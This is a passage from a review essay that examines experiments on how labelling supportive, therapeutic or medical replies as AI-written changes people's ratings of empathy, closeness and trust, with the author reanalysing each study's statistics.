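If people think AI cannot feel, they may also think it cannot look down on them. In the pilot study by Raveendhran and Foulk, participants rated the capacity to judge others negatively at 6.2 out of 7 for humans and 3.8 for AI. The researchers then asked 600 people to imagine arriving late to a job at a university bookstore and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants were assigned to describe the incident to either a coworker or an AI system, and all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from AI were less afraid of being judged (3.0 versus 3.5 on a 5-point scale) and less anxious (3.2 versus 3.7). A follow-up with 1,099 people found similar results when the human was a stranger on a support hotline.

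In a later study, 294 people talked with a GPT-4o chatbot about a bad encounter they'd had. The researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was a trained hotline worker. Those who were told it was an AI rated the support as more effective (d = 0.33), an effect about as large as Rubin's penalty but in the opposite direction. They were also more likely to say that it had shown more empathy than they expected.

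These results are compatible with Rubin's because the studies tested different questions. A source can easily beat expectations when people expect little from it, and people expect much more from a trained hotline worker than from the fellow participant in Rubin's studies. On the effectiveness scale, people rated whether they could "really count on this form of support" after negative encounters, which may favor a chatbot simply because it is always available. Being late for work is also embarrassing, so fear of judgement matters more than it would after a death. When Raveendhran and Foulk compared real human helpers with a real chatbot, people feared judgement less from the chatbot but felt no better overall.

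Still, the bookstore experiments held the message constant and found that the AI label improved how people felt. Effort doesn't explain that improvement. The belief that AI cannot feel explains both the improvement and the AI penalty, because it removes the comfort of being cared for as well as the fear of being judged. The size of the label's effect, and perhaps its direction, may therefore depend on whether a person mainly wants company or to avoid shame.

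### Whether the recipient's feeling is what counts

Some researchers think the question of whether AI can really have empathy gets too much attention. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) instead considers whether AI's expressions of empathy help the person who receives them. Its four writers, including the psychologist Paul Bloom, had previously disagreed about the value of empathy itself. They point out that people tire of empathizing, avoid it with strangers and favor their own group, while ChatGPT seemed to do none of these things in their informal tests. On this view, if someone feels understood and less alone after talking with a chatbot, that benefit is real even if the chatbot has no empathy.

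This is a persuasive answer to the claim that AI comfort is worthless because it is fake. It is less effective against the AI penalty, because recipients feel that penalty themselves. Rubin's participants felt less comforted and less understood when they thought a reply came from AI. Someone who cares only about the recipient's experience has to weigh that loss against the benefit of getting a reply when nobody else is awake.

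Defenders of AI empathy could not recover this loss by hiding the source. Inzlicht and colleagues call it dishonest and manipulative to offer AI empathy without disclosing it, so what matters is how people feel when they know. They also concede that recipients may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, which they left as an open empirical question in early 2024. Rubin's results suggest they were right to worry, although a drop of a third of a standard deviation leaves most of the comfort in place.

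## Getting-acquainted conversations with a partner labelled human or AI

In the experiments described so far, one person described a problem and the other replied. When strangers get to know each other, both talk about themselves, and how much each says may depend on who they think is reading. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues studied such exchanges with 492 students in Germany in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (published January 2026). They measured how close students felt to a partner, which is related to feeling heard but not the same.

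### The Fast Friends Procedure with six real students and six invented ones

The researchers used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, which the psychologist Arthur Aron and his colleagues published in 1997 as a way to bring strangers close quickly. Many people know it as the "36 questions to fall in love". Two people take turns answering the same questions, which grow more personal.

In this version, each student answered a question online and then read the partner's answer to it. Three introductory questions covered the partner's name, home and subject of study. The next eight were either small talk, such as a favorite season or a new ice cream flavor, or deep talk, such as what the student was proudest of or when they had last cried.

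The students read answers that the researchers had collected beforehand, not live replies. After five of the eight questions, the software added a delay of 3 to 10 seconds to suggest that the partner was still typing. The human answers came from laboratory sessions with 20 people, who believed that someone else in the room would read their answers. The researchers picked three women and three men from this group at random. They got the AI answers in February 2024 from PaLM 2, the Google model then behind the Bard chatbot, by asking it to invent six typical 25-year-old students and answer as each of them. They also used the invented introductions for the human partners, so "Anna" studied law in Freiburg whether a person or PaLM 2 had written her later answers.

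Because the answers were fixed, the partner never reacted to anything a student wrote. A student who described a parent's death would have read the same next message as one who described a failed exam. Heidelberg University's press release *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) misleadingly says that a person or a chatbot "responded to the answers". The experiment tested whether people grow closer to a partner who reveals personal things, but it could not test whether they feel closer to one who understands them.

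Students rated their closeness to their partner after the introductions and again at the end. Each time, they chose one of nine pictures of two circles, one representing the student and the other the partner. More overlap meant a higher score.

### Deep talk and small talk

All 322 students in Study 1 thought their partner was human. The table gives the average closeness scores. The starting scores are the final scores minus the rises that Kleinert and colleagues report.

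| Conversation | Who wrote the answers | After introductions | At the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep talk | AI | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |
| Deep talk | People | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
| Small talk | AI | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Small talk | People | 3.20 | 4.33 | 1.13 |

After deep talk, students felt closer to partners whose answers came from AI (p = 0.028, d about 0.36). After small talk, they felt closer to partners whose answers came from people, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The researchers had predicted that answers from people would create more closeness in both kinds of conversation, especially deep talk.

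The starting scores make the deep-talk result much less impressive. When students first rated closeness, they had all read the same kind of introduction from a supposed human, so any difference between the randomly assigned groups was due to chance. The deep-talk students who were about to read AI answers already felt 0.37 points closer to their partner than those who were about to read human ones, which is more than half of the final gap of 0.63 points. Closeness then rose by only 0.26 points more in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance (p is about 0.16, calculated from the reported statistics).

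Kleinert and colleagues compared only the final scores, as they had planned before collecting data. They argued that the introductions had already shaped the first ratings, so subtracting those ratings could remove part of the effect. This makes sense when some students know they are dealing with an AI, but in Study 1 both groups had the same introductions and label. The researchers also compared the increases from first to final ratings for deep talk and small talk combined, and found a practically negligible difference between AI and human answers. Study 1 therefore gives good evidence that PaLM 2's answers could build about as much closeness as a stranger's, but only weak evidence that they built more.

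### Did the AI reveal more?

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the deep-talk result to the partners' self-disclosure, which they measured with a program that calculates the share of words about the self, emotions and social life. The six AI characters scored 38.0 and the six people 32.3 (p = 0.002). Students also felt closer to partners with higher scores (a correlation of 0.24).

Kleinert and colleagues published the answers in translation. Asked when she last cried, the AI's Anna described the time "I told my mom about my breakup" and then a sad book. The human Anna wrote that she generally doesn't cry in front of others and that the last time was six or seven months ago. All six AI characters described two occasions and gave a reason for each, while several of the people gave only a date or could not remember. People have reasons to be guarded with a stranger that don't apply to an invented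 character.

But a high word count doesn't make an answer revealing, and the most revealing answers came from people. One wished that both her parents had gone to therapy before having children, and another described his grandfather reacting to the family's arrival at his deathbed. The AI characters mostly wished for more freedom, more encouragement or more time in nature. They also tended to repeat the question, which added two or three words about the self each time without revealing anything. For example, all six began their answer about having a year to live with some version of "If I knew I would suddenly die in a year, I would".

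The correlation with closeness is also weaker evidence than it seems. It covers 164 students but only 12 partners, and the AI partners generally had higher scores. Anything else that distinguished the AI answers, such as cheerfulness or tidy structure, would also have correlated with closeness. To test the explanation, researchers would need to vary how much the AI and human partners reveal.

### When students thought the partner was an AI

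Study 2 covered only deep talk. The researchers reused the two deep-talk groups from Study 1 and added 170 students who read the same answers but had learned from the consent form that their partner would be an AI. For about half of these students, the answers actually came from people. The paper does not report the two averages under the AI label, but they can be estimated from the others.

| Closeness at the end | Label: human | Label: AI | Row average |
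|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the answers | 4.48 | about 3.7 | 4.11 |
| A person wrote the answers | 3.85 | about 3.7 | 3.77 |
| Column average | 4.17 | 3.72 | |

The AI penalty was 0.45 points (p = 0.028, d about 0.25), somewhat smaller than in the single-reply experiments. Much of it was present at the first rating, when students with an "AI" partner scored about 2.7 and those with a "human" partner about 3.0. Closeness then rose almost as much under the AI label (1.03 points) as under the human label (1.21 points), and the difference could be chance. The starting gap may be a real effect of the label, since students knew the label before their first rating, but Study 1 shows that chance can produce a gap this large.

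The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "but only when labelled as human". That claim requires an interaction between source and label, and the one the researchers found was not significant (p = 0.155). AI answers led by 0.63 points under the human label and by almost nothing under the AI label. The difference between these leads is about 0.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 1.4. The average that most supports the claim, 4.48, also comes from a group that was ahead by chance at the start. Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested the same interaction with 456 people and found no sign of one.

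The claim could still be right. If AI answers do well because they seem to reveal a lot, they should lose that benefit when readers know that the mother and the breakup they mention are made up. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports mixed results from studies of machines that disclose things about themselves. In some, people shared deeper thoughts in return, but in others even deep disclosures by a chatbot did not create intimacy. An experiment would need about 1,300 people, nearly four times as many as Study 2, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of the size Kleinert and colleagues observed.

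The AI in Study 2 also claimed to have a grandmother and a shared apartment in Heidelberg. Most chatbots do not claim to have a human life, and the pretense may have put some students off more than the label did. The researchers excluded anyone who reported mental health difficulties or was in therapy, so the result may not apply to people who turn to a chatbot in distress.

A similar experiment, *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant penalty for the AI label. The researchers told Canadians and Germans that a matchmaking algorithm had found them either a human or an AI partner. All participants then read ChatGPT's answers to ten questions from Aron's procedure. Closeness averaged 4.11 on a 7-point scale under the human label and 3.85 under the AI label (p = 0.74).

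The researchers got that result after statistically adjusting for how much people liked the answers. But people rated the answers after learning the label, and they liked the same answers less when the match was an AI (5.09 versus 5.39, a difference unlikely to be due to chance). If the label makes people like the answers less, and they feel less close as a result, the adjustment removes the effect the experiment was designed to detect. Without the adjustment, the gap in closeness is still not significant (p is about 0.16), but its size, d of about 0.16, is compatible with a small penalty like the one in Study 2. The researchers also had to drop 192 of the 543 people they recruited because those people misidentified their match, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

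### The label changes what people write

Students in Study 2 wrote about 182 words over the whole conversation when they thought they were talking to an AI, compared with 198 when they thought they were talking to a human (p = 0.022). Their self-disclosure, as measured by word count, was about 34 under both labels. They seem to have put in less effort without becoming more guarded.

Kleinert and colleagues suggest that lower motivation explains the penalty, partly because students who wrote more also felt closer to their partner (a correlation of 0.26). That correlation is too weak to explain most of the 0.45-point penalty. Even if writing more made students feel closer, writing 16 fewer words would account for only about 0.12 points. Closeness could also have led students to write more, since people probably write more to someone they already like.

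A much smaller experiment found the same tendency. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 adults talked with two identical chatbots, one introduced as a research assistant named Sam and the other as Chatbot D12. They wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. This suggests that a label can affect people who don't believe it. However, their answers to D12 were more emotional and they rated it slightly friendlier, so they had not simply withdrawn from it.

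In both experiments, a short answer could do little to worsen the partner's replies, because the partner followed a script. In an ordinary conversation, as in Rubin's studies, the reply depends on what the person says, so someone who says only that work was bad may get a more generic reply than someone who explains that a manager mocked her in a meeting. People who write less to an AI may therefore feel less understood, even if the label doesn't change how they judge a given reply. Experiments with fixed replies cannot measure this part of the label's effect, and Yin's design excluded it.

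### A live conversation that helped under either label

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment with real conversation in 2018. In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho explains that they told some participants their partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot. A person wrote every reply because chatbots of the time could not give good, specific answers to someone describing feelings. Within each group, some participants talked about a concern and how they felt about it, and the rest talked about their schedule for the day. The conversations lasted 25 minutes, according to Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

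Participants who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer toward the partner afterward than those who talked about their schedule. They benefited equally and disclosed as much whether they thought the partner was a person or a chatbot.

This result conflicts with the AI penalty less than it appears to. Ho and colleagues tested whether the label changed how much people gained from talking about feelings rather than facts. An AI label could lower ratings of both kinds of conversation by the same amount and leave that gain unchanged. Similarly, in Study 2 of Kleinert's paper, students felt less close to a partner labelled AI from the beginning but grew closer to it at nearly the same rate as to one labelled human.

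The 2018 experiment was also small, with 98 participants according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, or roughly 49 for each label. With groups of that size, the chance of detecting a penalty as large as Kleinert's is only about one in four. Sample size cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed to be a person or a chatbot. Their feelings afterwards depended on how supportive the partner's responses were, not on whether they thought the partner was human. People with good news may care less about who hears it than people in trouble do, but a penalty present in every conversation should have shown up in a sample of this size.

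Responsiveness is a more likely reason for the difference. Ho's participants talked for 25 minutes with a partner who could ask about details and correct misunderstandings, so they had plenty of evidence that the partner was following them, whatever its label. Kleinert's students had no such evidence, so they had to rely more on what they already believed about people and machines. In *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (2021), emotional support reduced worry more when the partner also disclosed something about themselves. But a chatbot that talked about itself without offering support reduced stress less than one that did not respond at all. Kleinert's partners also talked only about themselves, which was enough to create some closeness but might have done little for someone who was upset.

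Expectations probably mattered as well. People who expected a chatbot in 2018 were instead talking to a thoughtful person, and the surprise may have offset any penalty from the AI label. Part of the benefit may also come from putting a worry into words, which helps no matter who is listening.

In a dissertation from the same year, however, Ho (2018) reported that people's disclosure and future well-being differed depending on whether the partner was a person or an AI. In the later article, Ho adds that chatbots can be more distracting than people in some conversations, and that the equal benefits depend on a chatbot responding as well as a person would.

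## Readers who judge replies written to someone else

If the AI penalty comes partly from wanting another person's concern, it should be smaller for people who read replies meant for someone else. Festor and colleagues concluded that it mostly disappears, because outside readers' judgments of relationship advice depended heavily on the wording and hardly at all on the label. But their averages are consistent with a small penalty that depends on how prominently the label appears.

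### Relationship advice with an occasional or a constant label

The advice came from an earlier project in which people and GPT-4 wrote to an imaginary friend whose relationship might be ending. The couple had been together for three months or 20 years, and the problem was either cheating or a move abroad. Festor and colleagues chose the 50 human-written and 50 AI-written texts that earlier readers had found the most human-sounding. Each participant rated five of these texts, all under the same label, so nobody could compare advice labelled "human" with advice labelled "AI".

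In the first experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the label three times and analyzed ratings from 641 people. In the second, they put the label on every page and analyzed ratings from 500. The table shows how much lower ratings were under the AI label than under the human one, averaged over both kinds of text.

| Rating (1 to 5) | AI penalty, three reminders | p | AI penalty, label on every page | p |
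|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.17 | 0.038 | 0.29 | 0.002 |
| Understanding | 0.12 | 0.195 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Sharing | 0.13 | 0.316 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| Care | 0.15 | 0.059 | 0.20 | 0.012 |

Festor and colleagues counted only p values below 0.01 as significant, after correcting for the number of tests. By that standard, the label had no significant effect in the first experiment. In the second, it lowered ratings for overall quality (d = 0.26) and sharing (d = 0.21 in the paper, though the averages imply about 0.28). At the usual threshold of 0.05, one of the four drops in the first experiment and all four in the second would have been significant. The label lowered ratings in all eight comparisons, but these are not eight independent results because each person gave all four ratings.

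The first experiment also used a rather blunt test. It was a test for any difference among the human-label, AI-label and no-label groups, and the no-label group scored almost the same as the human-label group. On every measure, the no-label score was closer to the human-label score than to the AI-label score. So the AI label probably lowers ratings more than the human label raises them, perhaps because readers assume that a person wrote unlabeled advice. This is only weak evidence, since the no-label group had lost about half its members.

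The penalties in the second experiment are more credible because Festor and colleagues no longer expected them. After the first experiment, they predicted that only the true source would affect quality and that nothing would affect sharing, but the label lowered both quality and sharing.

AI-written advice again scored higher than human-written advice in the second experiment, with d = 0.53 for quality and about 0.38 for care, calculated from the averages. But human and AI texts scored almost the same on sharing, so only the label made a clear difference there. This fits the pattern among recipients, who also seem to lose more of the sense that someone shares their feelings than of the sense that their feelings are understood.

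These results count against a large AI penalty for this kind of reader, but they do not refute the penalty itself. Missing a strict threshold does not show that there is no effect, and d = 0.26 is not far below the 0.34 that Rubin and colleagues found among recipients.

The penalty for an AI label may have been small in both experiments because Festor and colleagues chose texts that sounded human. A label might do more harm to advice full of stock phrases, which would confirm what the reader already expects of a chatbot. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to friendly AI text and stopped rating it lower, but that is a weaker explanation because the penalty was larger in the later experiment.

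### Noticing a label and keeping it in mind

Festor and colleagues excluded the 31 percent of participants who could not recall the label, so forgetting it does not fully explain the weak result in the first experiment. Some of the remaining participants had probably guessed correctly. The recall question offered five answers, three of them plausible: advice by humans, by AI, or by an unknown author. If everyone who had forgotten picked one of those three at random, a third would have passed and would make up more than a fifth of the people in the analysis.

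A participant can also remember the label but not think of it while judging the advice. They might read at the start that AI wrote the advice, become absorbed in reading about the end of a 20-year marriage, and not think of AI again until the final question mentions it. Putting the label on every page makes this less likely. The penalty grew on all four measures when the researchers did this, but different people took part, and some of the growth may be due to chance.

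Many readers can miss a less prominent label. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave German adults short nutrition texts by ChatGPT, with or without a one-sentence note underneath naming ChatGPT as the writer. Of the 383 people who got the note, only 159 (41.5 percent) said afterwards that the text had named a source, and 135 identified that source as AI. Trust averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it (d = 0.14, p = 0.061).

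Noticing the note did not reliably lower trust either. Readers who noticed it were less willing to share the information than those who missed it (3.34 versus 3.83), but they also tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition, so the note may not explain the difference. Readers probably want accuracy more than warmth from a text about supplements. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) supports this explanation. In it, 261 people judged writers across six kinds of communication, and learning that a writer had used AI generally made the writer seem less caring, trustworthy, competent and likable. The drops were sharpest for social and interpersonal writing. Readers mentioned lost sincerity and less effort, and some thought AI did not belong in such writing.

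Readers' expectations of chatbots can also lower their ratings of a reply labeled as AI. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed people real medical questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public. Each participant imagined being the patient and read one answer by a doctor or ChatGPT, labeled as coming from either one regardless of who wrote it. The chatbot label lowered empathy ratings by 0.35 points out of 5 for ChatGPT's answers and by 0.25 for the doctors' answers, with no sign that the label's effect depended on the real author.

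Ruben and colleagues kept 1,454 of their 2,484 participants, because the rest failed an attention check, could not summarize the question or misidentified the stated author. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the doctor label and 476 the chatbot label. If equal numbers started under each label, about 79 percent of the doctor-label group passed the checks, compared with 38 percent of the chatbot-label group. Inattention to the question should have affected both groups equally, so many people in the chatbot-label group must have missed the label, forgotten it or not believed it. They may have assumed that a doctor was answering, because the instructions had just told them about a forum called AskDocs.

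The penalty of about 0.3 points therefore comes from comparing most of one group with an unusual minority of the other. People who noticed the chatbot label may have been more careful readers or more interested in AI, and either difference could have raised or lowered their ratings.

### ChatGPT and crisis-line volunteers

In the four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, participants read up to ten first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one human and one AI reply. Those who were told the sources saw both labels with every account, which made the source hard to overlook. Participants rated each reply's compassion on a 5-point scale, using statements about whether it reflected the person's emotions, was compassionate and was impersonal (reverse-scored).

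For the first two experiments, ten people recruited online wrote the human replies. Seven graduate students and research assistants ranked the writers for compassion, and the researchers used the five ranked highest. For the other two experiments, five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, a group of telephone helplines, wrote the human replies. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used them all.

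| Experiment | Human writers | Readers | AI lead, readers blind | AI lead, sources disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five selected laypeople | 54 | 0.58 | – |
| 2 | Five selected laypeople | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Five crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | 58 | – | 0.50 |

In the two experiments that compared blind and informed readers, disclosure cut the AI's lead by more than half, by 0.38 points among the laypeople and 0.45 among the volunteers. Both reductions are larger than the 0.29-point penalty for quality in Festor's second experiment, though the comparison is rough because the scales measure different things. The side-by-side labels are a likely reason for the difference. Readers who see "AI" above one reply and "human" above the other can hardly forget the source. They can also guess what the researchers are studying and may adjust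 their ratings to fit their views about AI.

The comparison with crisis responders is weaker evidence about expertise than it seems. The volunteers had trained to help callers by telephone, where they can ask questions and hear changes in the caller's voice, but here each wrote a single message to someone who would not reply. The researchers had also chosen the laypeople, but not the volunteers, for their compassionate writing. In a supplementary comparison, readers found the five volunteers' replies no more compassionate than the laypeople's, so crisis training apparently gave these volunteers no visible advantage in one short text.

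In the fourth experiment, readers who knew the source of each reply also scored it for understanding, validation and caring. AI replies scored higher on all three, with by far the largest gap on caring (3.24 versus 2.69). This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Rubin and colleagues that an AI label does the most harm to replies that emphasize sharing or care. The caring statements concerned what the text did, such as expressing concern or offering comfort, and a reader can agree that a message expresses concern while thinking that its writer feels none. The experiment also had no group that scored the replies without knowing their sources, so the AI lead on caring might have been even larger without the labels.

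AI's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones (0.67 points versus 0.24 in the second experiment, and 0.71 versus 0.51 in the third). As far as the researchers could tell, disclosure reduced the lead by about the same amount for both. In the study by Folk, Yu and Dunn, people sharing good news did not seem to mind a chatbot. If this were true of good news in general, disclosure should have mattered less for the good experiences here. But detecting such a difference takes a large sample, and outside readers may not feel the way people sharing their own news do.

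### Medical advice from a doctor, a chatbot or both

Humans check many AI-written messages before they reach the recipient. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested whether this makes the messages more acceptable in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They compared three labels for the source of medical answers: a doctor, an AI chatbot, and an AI chatbot whose answers a doctor had reviewed. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to escape). ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited them, so only the third label was accurate.

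The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. Those who saw the AI label rated the advice as less empathic than those who saw the doctor label did (d = 0.27), as did those who saw the combined doctor-and-AI label (d = 0.26). The two AI groups did not differ detectably. Both also rated the advice as less reliable than the doctor-label group did (d = 0.28 and 0.29). A second study found similar results in 1,230 people who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Only about 10 percent of those who finished it misidentified the label.

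Readers did not find advice labeled as coming from both a chatbot and a doctor more empathetic or more reliable than advice labeled as the chatbot's alone. If they objected only to the absence of anyone who could feel, the doctor's involvement should have restored some of the empathy. They might have assumed that the doctor only checked the facts, but then the advice should at least have seemed more reliable. Readers seem to have reacted to any AI involvement, as Rubin's participants did when they suspected AI help with a "human" reply. The wording of the label may also matter, since Reis and colleagues described a chatbot with a doctor's corrections, and a doctor who uses AI to polish a message might be rated more favorably.

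In both studies, the label had no effect on how easy participants found the advice to understand, so they did not rate advice labelled as AI lower on everything. Readers can judge clarity from the words alone, as with accuracy in Yin's experiment.

Participants in the second study were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI (d of at least 0.31). But when Reis and colleagues offered them a link to the supposed service, 18.5 percent of those shown the AI label saved it, compared with 19.3 percent for the doctor label and 22.9 percent for the combined label. These differences could be due to chance, and saving a link may reflect curiosity more than trust. None of the participants had asked the medical questions themselves, and someone worried about their own colonoscopy might judge differently.

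The penalty of 0.27 for empathy is close to Festor's 0.26 for quality, and both are smaller than the 0.34 and 0.49 that Rubin's and Yin's teams found among recipients. We would expect this if recipients mind AI authorship more than outside readers do. But the studies also differ in topic, scale and label, and none gave the same labeled replies to both groups.

### Trainee therapists and repeated ratings

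In *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, Dolan (2026) reports that Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain found a much stronger reaction among 84 graduate students of clinical psychology. The students, who all had three to six months of clinical internship experience, read three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three written by a customized version of ChatGPT. They rated empathy, professionalism and factual correctness in three phases.

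With the sources hidden, the students rated the AI transcripts higher on all three measures. The researchers then swapped the labels, and the students preferred the AI transcripts, which they now believed were human. Finally, the researchers revealed the true sources, and the students rated the real therapists higher on all three.

The phase with swapped labels can't by itself separate the effect of better AI wording from a preference for the human label, because both favored the same transcripts. The notable result is the reversal in the last phase, when these students knew the sources and did not prefer AI, whereas Ovsyannikova's readers still did. As future therapists, the students had a professional reason to value human therapy. They had also just learned that the researchers had misled them about who wrote what, and those who had praised the AI as a good therapist may have wanted to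 revise that judgment. With only three transcripts of each kind, one especially good or bad session could also have shifted the averages a lot.

An earlier study from the same group, *Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024), has a similar weakness but a more puzzling result. In it, 140 people, many of them students, rated human and ChatGPT replies to ten personal problems, such as a lack of motivation. They believed human counselors had written all the replies, and they rated ChatGPT's higher for authenticity, professionalism and practicality. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same replies after being told which were ChatGPT's. This time the human replies scored higher for authenticity (d = 0.45), and the differences in professionalism and practicality were too small to distinguish from chance.

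Ratings of ChatGPT's replies barely changed after participants learned that AI had written them, although an AI penalty should have lowered them. Ratings of the human replies rose instead (d = 0.42 to 0.57), even though participants had believed all along that people wrote them. Knowing that some replies came from a machine may have made the human ones seem more valuable by contrast. Or participants may have become more generous over the six months, while the AI label held ChatGPT's ratings down. Jain and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they had no group that rated the replies twice without learning the sources.

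### When readers guess the source

Some researchers don't tell readers who wrote a reply, but ask them to guess and then compare ratings by guess. The differences can look large. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, people read replies by therapists and ChatGPT and guessed who had written each one. ChatGPT's replies averaged 30.0 when readers thought a therapist had written them and 25.5 when they thought ChatGPT had. For the therapists' replies, the averages were 28.8 and 22.7.

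As with suspected AI help, readers may guess that a machine wrote a reply because they have a low opinion of it. These gaps could therefore appear even if a label had no effect, so they are not estimates of the AI penalty.

Even licensed clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed the source of psychological advice with only about chance accuracy, yet they rated advice higher when they attributed it to experts. Their poor accuracy rules out the explanation that they recognized the experts' advice and rated it higher for that reason. They may have been biased in favor of human experts, or assumed that the advice they liked best came from an expert.

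## Whether better AI wording outweighs the AI label

Someone who opens a chatbot usually knows it is AI, so the AI advantage and the AI penalty affect them at the same time. They rate its reply above a person's only if the advantage is larger than the penalty.

### The two effects on one scale

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues' *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) reviews the research on both effects and reports that people still prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate AI's higher. According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, the review covers 23 studies, and in the most common design, separate raters judged replies to invented situations. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* accompanies the review and pools the results.

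*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, including Ong, 2026) reports an estimated AI advantage of 0.54 in Hedges' g (Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size), based on 19 effect sizes that all favor AI. This means that a random rating of an AI reply would be higher than a random rating of a human one about 65 percent of the time. The paper also cites a review of medical research, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), in which 13 of 15 studies favored the chatbot. All of those comparisons used written answers, so the doctors and nurses could not comfort anyone with their voice or face.

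The AI penalty seems to be smaller. In the experiments described so far, it ranges from 0.16 for closeness to a supposed romantic match to 0.49 for feeling heard. The average of seven of these estimates, weighted by sample size, is about 0.3. This is only a rough figure. It may be too high because it leaves out the conversations in which the AI label made no difference or helped, but any participants who overlooked or disbelieved their label would have lowered it.

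Subtracting the AI label's penalty (0.3) from the advantage of AI wording (0.54) suggests that AI replies labeled as AI should still rate about 0.2 standard deviations above human ones, a lead too small to notice in most individual cases. Results from the experiments that measured both effects vary widely around that average. The table gives each result in points on the experiment's own scale.

| Experiment | What people rated | AI advantage | AI penalty | AI lead with true labels |
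|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Feeling heard about their own situation | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.1 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness after talking about themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | about −0.1 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 2 | Compassion toward someone else | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 3 | Compassion toward someone else | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
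| Festor and colleagues, experiment 2 | Quality of advice to someone else | about 0.6 | 0.29 | about 0.3 |
| Ruben and colleagues | Empathy toward a patient they imagined being | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

(For Ovsyannikova's experiments, the advantage is the AI lead among blind readers and the penalty is how much of it disappeared when readers learned the sources.)

In the two experiments where people had written or spoken about their own lives, the penalty for the AI label cancelled the whole advantage of the AI wording. In the experiments where people judged replies to somebody else, it cancelled between 29 and 58 percent of the advantage. This again suggests that recipients mind AI authorship more than outside readers do. But the evidence on recipients comes from only two experiments, and in one of them, Kleinert's, part of the AI advantage came from a group that was ahead by chance.

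The human writers also differed, which may matter as much as who was reading. Ruben and colleagues used answers that doctors had posted on Reddit. Research assistants who did not know the sources rated how hurried each answer seemed on a 3-point scale. The doctors' answers averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's averaged 1.11. ChatGPT's answers also contained more reassurance, more validation of feelings and more encouragement to follow up. Doctors with more time might have written answers much closer to ChatGPT's, even if patients minded an AI label just as much.

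Ruben's participants also rated trust and the quality of the information. The chatbot label lowered trust by 0.36 points and information quality by 0.19, yet ChatGPT's answers still scored higher than the doctors' on both when correctly labeled. Ruben and colleagues excluded so many people from the chatbot-label groups that their estimate of how much the label lowered empathy ratings is uncertain. But the effect would have to be more than three times as large to erase ChatGPT's lead.

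*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that the two effects do not contradict each other because one is a judgment about the response and the other a judgment about its source. The distinction is useful, but people's beliefs about the source also affect how they judge the response. Ruben's participants thought less of the same medical information when it was attributed to a chatbot, and Yin's recipients found the same summary of their own words less accurate when it was attributed to AI.

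### Where the better wording comes from

Gueorguieva and colleagues gave 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support to three language models and to hired writers with a background in psychology. Other people rated the human replies 3.71 for empathy on average, and each model's replies between 4.14 and 4.20. Length can't explain the difference, because GPT-4 Turbo's replies were as long as the human replies, which averaged 234 words, and the other two models' replies were much shorter.

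The researchers then marked each phrase in the replies with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling or giving advice. The models nearly always used the same few tactics in much the same order. They restated what the person had said and validated their feelings, sometimes added a word of sympathy or encouragement, and then gave advice or information. This opening pattern matched 88 to 92 percent of the AI replies and 61 percent of the human ones. About 17 percent of the human replies mentioned the writer's own experience, while none of the AI replies did.

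Dartmouth College psychologist Mark Thornton offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science article. He compares AI empathy to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most individual guesses. A model trained on the writing of millions of people produces something like their typical comforting message, without the clumsy remarks any one person might make. This fits the finding that Bing's replies varied less in quality than those of Yin's human writers.

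Regular users who learn to recognize the models' usual pattern could tell from the wording that AI wrote a message. They might then apply the AI penalty even without a label.

### AI labels outside emotional support

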